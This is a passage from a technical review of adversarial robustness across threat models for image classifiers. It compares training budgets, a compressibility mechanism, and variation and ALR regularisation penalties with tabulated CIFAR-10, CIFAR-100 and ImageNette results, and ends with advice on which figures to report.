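When only the budget changes, the problem of scale disappears. In September 2026, Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate networks at different $\ell_\infty$ budgets and tested each of them at all the others. These are the accuracies (%) of their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks under 20-step PGD, with budgets in units of 1/255:

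| Training budget | Clean | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Gap from 1 to 8 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | +57.9 |
| 1 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 | +66.3 |
| 2 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 | +57.1 |
| 4 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 | +47.4 |
| 8 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 | +37.2 |

Hou and Liu emphasise that each network outperforms the others at its own training budget. This holds except at 4/255, where the network trained at 8/255 is ahead by 0.2 points. The last column is more useful for predicting gaps. At a source budget of 1/255, the four adversarially trained networks have accuracies within 7 points of one another, but their gaps to 8/255 range from 37 to 66 points, and the network with the best source accuracy has the largest gap.

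Risse and colleagues suggest that training moves decision boundaries only just past the training budget. If so, accuracy should drop faster beyond that budget than before it. In these results it does, but not by much. The network trained at 1/255 loses 6.3 points over the first step of 1/255, which reaches its training budget, and 10.0 over the next. The one trained at 2/255 loses 6.5 points over the step up to its budget and then about 9 per step. For the network trained at 4/255, the loss per step rises from 6.6 points before the budget to 7.3 after it. The network trained at 8/255 loses a steady 5.6 to 5.8 points per step between 4/255 and 8/255. A developer who underestimates the attacker's $\ell_\infty$ budget by one brightness step can therefore expect to lose roughly 7 to 10 points on networks like these.

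Robustness curves can cross in other architectures too. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with different shares of adversarial examples. The network trained with 25% adversarial examples had an accuracy of 51.9% at 2/255 and 11.3% at 8/255. The one trained with 50% had 51.0% and 17.9%. The 25% network is therefore slightly better at the source budget of 2/255 but clearly worse at the target budget of 8/255.

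Hou and Liu propose a network that takes the attacker's budget as an extra input and rescales its internal features accordingly. Given the correct budget each time, it nearly matched or beat the best of the separate CIFAR-10 networks, with 93.9% on clean images and 45.2% at 8/255. But changing the extra input changes the classifier, so these two figures do not describe one fixed classifier, and a defender rarely knows the attacker's budget. With the input fixed at 8/255, accuracy was 83.7% at a budget of 1/255 and 45.2% at 8/255. Both figures are better than ordinary training achieves, but the gap of 38.6 points is slightly larger than the 37.2 in the table. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, the method failed to keep up with a larger architecture, reaching 21.8% at 8/255 compared with 39.6% for a network trained at that budget.

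The paper includes one test outside images. A language model sorted news articles by topic while an attack called TextFooler replaced words with similar ones. The budget set how far a replacement could differ in meaning. Hou and Liu describe the same trade-off as for images, but their figures show much less specialisation. The model trained at the largest budget, 0.9, was the most accurate of the ordinary adversarially trained models at every budget from 0.3 upwards. At 0.5, it reached 33.9%, while the model trained at 0.5 reached 29.6%. On unaltered text, the model trained at 0.9 reached 93.1%, only 1.1 percentage points below the model trained without attacks. Simply training against the strongest attack would have made sense here.

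### Why weakness in two norms can go together

Containment allows a network to be robust in $\ell_\infty$ and fragile in $\ell_2$, or the reverse. Barsbey and colleagues describe a mechanism that makes networks less robust in both norms. They study compressible networks, in which a few neurons or directions account for most of the total weight, so engineers can remove the rest with little loss of clean accuracy.

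Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The most it can stretch a change in $\ell_2$ is the matrix's largest singular value. In $\ell_\infty$, it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, where each row belongs to one neuron. The three matrices below have the same total weight, measured by the sum of the squared entries:

| Rows of the matrix | Largest stretch in $\ell_2$ | Largest stretch in $\ell_\infty$ |
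|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 1.41 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1.41 | 1 |

The first matrix spreads its weight evenly. The second puts all of it into one neuron, which increases both stretches. This always maximises the $\ell_2$ stretch for a given total weight, because a matrix with a single nonzero row has only one nonzero singular value. The third matrix also has only one nonzero singular value, but its rows are no longer than those of the first, so only the $\ell_2$ stretch grows. Concentrating the weight in one direction therefore need not raise the $\ell_\infty$ stretch.

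In practice, the two stretches seem to rise together. Barsbey and colleagues took random matrices, held the total weight fixed, and changed the entries step by step to increase one of the stretches. On average over ten runs, increasing either stretch also increased the other. The effect can be large. Replacing 400 equal singular values with four equal ones of the same total weight increases the largest stretch in $\ell_2$ tenfold.

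Trained networks followed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, penalties that concentrate weight in a few neurons and low-rank layers that concentrate it in a few directions both lowered accuracy under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, in a fully connected network and in a ResNet-18. A very mild penalty on neurons sometimes helped slightly, but stronger penalties lowered accuracy. Adversarial training raised robustness overall, but more compressible networks remained less robust than less compressible ones.

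This is a reason to expect that changes in architecture or training that hurt $\ell_2$ robustness will often hurt $\ell_\infty$ robustness too. It doesn't bound the gap between the two robust accuracies, which can fall together and stay far apart. The general inequalities between the two stretches allow them to differ by a factor of up to $\sqrt h$ for a layer with $h$ inputs and $h$ outputs, or about 45 for the 2,000-unit layers in the fully connected network. The mechanism also concerns noise of bounded norm, so it doesn't explain why the $\ell_\infty$-trained network in the first table keeps 59% accuracy under $\ell_2$ but 6% under StAdv.

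Barsbey and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, a vision-language model that matches pictures with captions, under increasing pressure to concentrate its weights. They then had it classify ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes without further training. Accuracy under attack fell as the pressure increased, so compressibility can make vision-language models less robust too. However, they compared norms only on CIFAR-10, so the CLIP experiment doesn't provide a gap between two threat models.

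## Training a network to make the gap smaller

Since variation and displacement bound the gap, developers can penalise either one in the training loss. This may not shrink the gap, because a loose bound can fall a long way without the gap changing. In the prediction test above, for example, regularisation reduced the rise in loss when the $\ell_\infty$ radius doubled, but the new bound was still too loose to rule out the original rise. Whether these penalties work therefore has to be tested experimentally.

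### The two penalties

Dai and colleagues (2022) add the source variation to the usual objective of adversarial training, and call the method variation regularisation:

$$\min_f\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{u,v\in S(x_i)}\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2\Big].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary adversarial training. For an $\ell_p$ source, each training step runs PGD on the loss to find an adversarial example for each image. It then estimates the variation of the logits with ten steps of the two-point search described earlier, adds $\lambda$ times this estimate to the loss on the adversarial example, and updates the weights.

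Dai and colleagues (2025) penalise displacement instead, under the name adversarial $\ell_2$ regularisation (ALR):

$$R_{\text{ALR}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x_i)\|_2 .$$

This needs a search for one point rather than two, and they shorten the search to a single step.

Variation always lies between one and two times displacement, and both extremes occur. If the logits are linear and the set is a ball, variation is exactly twice displacement. If the attacker can move a single logit in only one direction, the two are equal.

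The same $\lambda$ therefore means a stronger penalty in the first method. The 2025 paper compares them using $\lambda = 0.2$ for variation and $0.5$ for ALR, which would correspond to 0.4 and 0.5 in the linear case. Union accuracy over the twelve attacks of the previous section was nearly the same for the two methods, at 5.4% and 5.9% for $\ell_2$-trained networks, and 5.1% and 5.5% for $\ell_\infty$-trained ones.

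Neither penalty uses the image's label. An older method, adversarial logit pairing, also penalises the distance from the clean logits, but measures it at the example that most increases the loss. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, compares the predicted probabilities instead of the logits.

### Results with variation regularisation

The table shows the 2022 paper's accuracy results (%) for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. In every target column, the attacker may also use the source attack.

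| Source | $\lambda$ | Clean | Source | $\ell_\infty$, 12/255 | $\ell_2$, 1.0 | StAdv | Union of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 24.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 24.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 0 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 6.4 | 34.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 13.4 | 40.7 | 34.4 | 11.8 |

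Source accuracy rose slightly in both cases, so the gaps to StAdv and to the union shrank because accuracy under the target improved. Clean accuracy fell, however. The $\ell_\infty$ network gained 10.1 points of union accuracy and lost 9.9 points on clean images. This tradeoff gets worse as the penalty grows. At $\lambda=0.3$, union accuracy was 8.3% and clean accuracy was 79.4%, so the last increase in $\lambda$ raised union accuracy by 4.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 6.5. The $\ell_2$ network had a much better tradeoff, gaining 33.6 points under StAdv and losing 3.3 on clean images.

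These gains are larger than the variation between training runs. Over three runs, the average union accuracy of the $\ell_\infty$ networks rose from 2.2% to 13.4%, with standard deviations below one point. StAdv accuracy of the $\ell_2$ networks rose from 1.2% to 33.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points for the penalised networks.

For one target, $\ell_2$ at 1.0, the accuracy gap with the $\ell_\infty$ source grew instead, from 22.5 to 24.5 points. Yet the same paper reports that the cross-entropy gap to $\ell_2$ targets shrank as $\lambda$ increased. A less confident network would produce this combination, because each error would add less to the cross-entropy without errors becoming rarer.

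Other starting points gave better bargains:

- With LPIPS as the source, at a budget of 0.5, the penalty raised union accuracy under $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, StAdv and ReColor attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%, and clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Doubling the LPIPS budget without a penalty reached 27.8%, but clean accuracy was then 71.6%.
- With TRADES in place of ordinary adversarial training, the $\ell_\infty$ ResNet-18 had a union accuracy of 11.8% and a clean accuracy of 79.1%, six points more than the penalised network in the table.

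On CIFAR-100 the $\ell_\infty$ network lost 6.0 points on clean images and gained 1.1 points of union accuracy, which is hard to recommend.

Training on the targets is better when they are already known. A ResNet-18 trained on all four targets together reached a union accuracy of 27.2% and a clean accuracy of 77.8%. The penalised $\ell_\infty$ network reached a union accuracy of 10.6% under the same four attacks, and its clean accuracy was also lower.

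Variation regularisation can triple the computation needed for training, because every step of the search for variation needs gradients at two more points. For the $\ell_2$ source, a single search step worked nearly as well as ten, with a union accuracy of 10.1% compared with 11.8%. A single step failed for the $\ell_\infty$ source, because adversarial training with one-step attacks already works badly there.

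### Adding new attacks by fine-tuning

The 2025 paper applies ALR to what it calls continual robust training. Developers first train a network against the attacks they know. Whenever someone publishes a new attack, the developers fine-tune the network for a few epochs instead of starting again. They accept a higher loss for a grace period after each discovery, but want the loss under all known attacks to fall again quickly. Fine-tuning on the new attack can destroy robustness to the old ones.

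In the paper's leading example, a CIFAR-10 network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks had 69.7% accuracy under them. After ten epochs of fine-tuning on StAdv alone, its accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks fell by 24.3 points. With the ALR penalty in both stages, that accuracy fell by 7.6 points, from 69.8% to 62.2%. The network trained with ALR was also more accurate after fine-tuning under StAdv (61.5% against 54.5%) and on clean images (87.2% against 80.9%).

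The appendix contains the same experiment for other datasets and initial attacks. ImageNette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. All figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy over ten epochs of fine-tuning on StAdv alone.

| Dataset | Initial attack | Lost under initial attack, no penalty | Lost, ALR | Gained under StAdv, no penalty | Gained, ALR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 24.3 | 7.6 | 52.4 | 13.3 |
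| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 20.3 | 15.8 | 41.0 | 23.1 |
| ImageNette | $\ell_2$ | 6.1 | 6.5 | 57.7 | 43.4 |
| ImageNette | $\ell_\infty$ | 6.4 | 16.9 | 10.2 | 12.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$ | 23.4 | 13.7 | 26.6 | 17.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 12.2 | 24.2 | 14.4 | 24.0 |

The leading example is the most favourable of the six. ALR reduced forgetting in three cases, made almost no difference in one, and increased it in two. These are single runs, and some of the differences are unstable. With 25 epochs instead of ten, the ImageNette result for $\ell_\infty$ reversed, and the losses were 13.4 points without the penalty and 7.8 with it. The CIFAR-100 result for $\ell_\infty$ did not reverse.

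In five of the six rows, the network that gained more under StAdv also lost more under its initial attack. This suggests why the leading example succeeded. With ALR, the network already had 48.2% accuracy under StAdv before fine-tuning, compared with 2.1% without it, so fine-tuning had much less to change. The penalty may help mainly by giving fine-tuning a better starting point, and less by protecting old robustness during fine-tuning.

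Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the second effect separately on 144 pairs of attacks. They trained ImageNette networks against each of twelve attacks without any penalty, then fine-tuned each network for each of the twelve, with and without ALR. When both attacks were of the same type, the new one had a larger budget. ALR in fine-tuning raised union accuracy for most pairs. The largest gain was 8.7 points, for StAdv followed by Kaleidoscope. But accuracy under the initial attack showed no clear trend, and it generally fell when the new attack was $\ell_\infty$. Clean accuracy also fell. In a companion experiment that used ALR only in initial training, accuracy rose for most pairs under the initial attack, the new attack and their union.

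### Replay and the alternatives

Fine-tuning on the new attack alone is a deliberately harsh test. Developers still have the old attacks and can keep training on them, which the paper calls replay. The paper's version of replay adapts a rule from Croce and Hein (2022) that picks one attack for each batch, with probability proportional to the network's recent average loss under that attack. In the leading example, replay without a penalty reduced the drop in $\ell_2$ accuracy from 24.3 to 11.8 points.

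Another form of replay, which takes more compute, runs every known attack on every image and trains on the worst. The next table gives union accuracy (%) after all four attacks ($\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$, StAdv and ReColor) had become known, with ten epochs of fine-tuning for each new attack. The last column is for networks trained from scratch on the worst of the four attacks.

| Dataset | Initial attack | One attack per batch | One attack per batch, ALR | Worst attack per image | From scratch |
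|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 29.4 | 34.9 | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 37.2 | 38.2 | 41.5 | 37.4 |
| ImageNette | $\ell_2$ | 36.3 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 55.3 |
| ImageNette | $\ell_\infty$ | 50.6 | 52.0 | 54.2 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$ | 10.6 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 15.8 | 16.0 | 18.6 | 19.2 |

ALR helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette but not on CIFAR-100, where Dai and colleagues (2025) suspect that robustness to several attacks is too hard to achieve. Training on the worst attack for each image, without any penalty, beat ALR in five of the six rows but took longer. For the last attack in the first row, it took 8.5 hours, compared with 3.4 for ALR.

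Other work tackles forgetting without a penalty on the logits. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes a network with several specialised defence modules and learned routers that select and combine them. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which developers have only a few adversarial examples of each new attack and no program to generate more.

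### What the penalty costs in time

The 2025 paper gives conflicting training times. For the CIFAR-10 networks first trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, its main table lists 8.68 hours without ALR and 17.17 hours with it. The appendix lists 8.35 and 11.15 hours for networks with exactly the same accuracies. ALR therefore made initial training either about a third longer or about twice as long. The tables may differ because just one of them uses the paper's rule of counting training from scratch only up to the best epoch. The CIFAR-100 results also contain an error, listing 75.5 hours for a ten-epoch run whose 25-epoch version took 8.3 hours.

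The conflict affects the main comparison. The paper uses the higher figure to get a total of 26.9 hours for initial training and three rounds of fine-tuning with ALR. With the lower figure, the total is 20.8 hours. The abstract of the published version calls the overhead "little" without giving hours. Dai and colleagues' conference slides report that each update is over three times as fast as training from scratch. That agrees with the appendix, where adding StAdv took 3.5 hours with ALR and replay, and training from scratch on randomly chosen attacks took 10.9 hours.

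The time saving depends on the attacks being discovered one at a time. Retraining from scratch after each discovery would take about 44 hours in total, according to the paper. If all four attacks are known at the start, a single training run on randomly chosen attacks takes 12 to 13 hours, less than the whole sequence with ALR. However, its union accuracy was 30.8%, compared with 34.9% for the ALR sequence.

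### Does lower displacement explain the gains?

The correlation between displacement and the loss gap, mentioned earlier, comes from three fine-tuning runs: one with ALR, one with a penalty based on random noise, and one with no penalty. Displacement and the loss gap both stayed lower with either penalty than with none.

The theory predicts this, but it is weak evidence for cause and effect. There were only three runs, and successive epochs of one run are not independent. Any two quantities that drift upwards during fine-tuning will be correlated. Confidence could also affect both quantities, because rescaling the logits usually changes both. Dividing the displacement by the typical margin would remove this effect of scale.

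The separate losses are more informative than the gap, which grew during fine-tuning with or without a penalty. Without a penalty, clean loss fell while union loss rose. With a penalty, both losses fell, so the networks improved on clean and attacked images, but the gap still grew because clean loss fell faster.

The random-noise penalties test the explanation better. They measure how far noise added to the image moves the logits, without searching for the worst change. The table gives accuracy (%) for CIFAR-10 networks trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with each penalty used in initial training.

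| Penalty | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ (source) | StAdv | Gap to StAdv (points) | Union of twelve attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 51.0 | 6.3 | 44.6 | 1.3 |
| Variation | 82.6 | 51.5 | 19.0 | 32.6 | 5.1 |
| ALR | 83.2 | 51.5 | 19.5 | 32.0 | 5.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.7 | 46.1 | 34.6 | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| Uniform noise | 78.0 | 40.6 | 42.3 | −1.7 | 8.4 |

Noise raised StAdv accuracy more than either worst-case penalty did. The 2025 paper introduces noise as an approximation to ALR that takes less compute, but the noise covers a very different region. It is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for each colour value. If those values run from 0 to 1, its typical Euclidean length is $0.2\times55.4\approx11$, or 22 times the usual $\ell_2$ budget. Smoothness over a wide region may therefore matter more for StAdv than the worst-case displacement within the source set. The noise penalties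 could still work partly by lowering that displacement, which the uniform noise penalty did during fine-tuning.

During fine-tuning, however, uniform noise reduced union accuracy for many of the 144 ImageNette pairs, although it had lowered both displacement and the loss gap on CIFAR-10. These results come from different datasets, so they do not directly contradict each other, but a smaller loss gap cannot replace measuring accuracy.

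Three other results complicate the explanation:

- TRADES without either penalty did about as well as variation regularisation against larger $\ell_p$ budgets. From the $\ell_2$ source, its accuracy was 13.1% under $\ell_\infty$ at 12/255 and 43.6% under $\ell_2$ at 1.0. Under StAdv it was only 1.9%, so the large StAdv gain does seem to depend on penalising the logits.
- Some of the benefit comes from better training against the source. A network trained against ten-step ReColor attacks had 86.6% accuracy under those attacks but 39.1% when the attack ran for 100 steps. With variation regularisation, the longer attack left 72.9%. The ordinary network had overfitted to a weak attack, and the penalty largely prevented this.
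- Low displacement under a narrow source does not carry over to everything. Dai and colleagues (2025) used ALR with each of twelve initial attacks on CIFAR-10. At the strongest setting, average accuracy over the twelve attacks rose for eleven of the networks. Union accuracy exceeded 1% only for those trained against $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$, ReColor or JPEG attacks.

The StAdv figures may be unreliable. For the $\ell_p$ attacks, the 2022 paper ran all of AutoAttack on two penalised networks, and the gradient-free Square Attack found no further errors, which is evidence against masked gradients. There is no such check for StAdv. The 2025 paper lists an $\ell_\infty$ network trained with ALR at 19.5% StAdv accuracy in one table and 34.8% in another. The clean accuracy is 83.18% in both tables and the $\ell_\infty$ accuracy agrees to within 0.02 points, so both entries are probably for the same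 network. If so, the way the attack was run changed the result by 15 points, more than the 13 points ALR gained in the table above.

### Numbers to report beside the gap

The gap in accuracy can shrink just because source accuracy falls. A classifier that always gives the same answer, for example, has no gap. With uniform noise, the gap from $\ell_\infty$ to the union of twelve attacks fell from 49.7 to 32.2 points. Lower source accuracy accounted for 10.4 points of this reduction and higher union accuracy for 7.1.

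The gap can also grow while accuracy under attack improves, so the gap alone is not enough to judge whether regularisation helped. For the network trained with LPIPS at 0.5, variation regularisation raised accuracy under the strongest LPIPS attack from 2.2% to 29.7%, and union accuracy under the other four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%. The gap between them grew from 0.1 to 4.8 points.

A claim that some training method narrows the gap should therefore come with these figures, for the new network and for one trained without the method:

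- Clean accuracy, source accuracy and target accuracy, plus union accuracy when the attacker can choose among several attacks.
- The clean, source and target losses, if the claim is about loss.
- The budget and number of steps of each attack, including a longer attack than the one used in training.
- The penalty strength, the number of training runs, the spread between them, and the full training time.

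The most useful baseline has about the same clean accuracy as the penalised network. Simpler methods, such as training with a larger perturbation budget, can usually add some robustness while lowering clean accuracy, so a penalty is worth using only if it gives more robustness than they do at the same clean accuracy.
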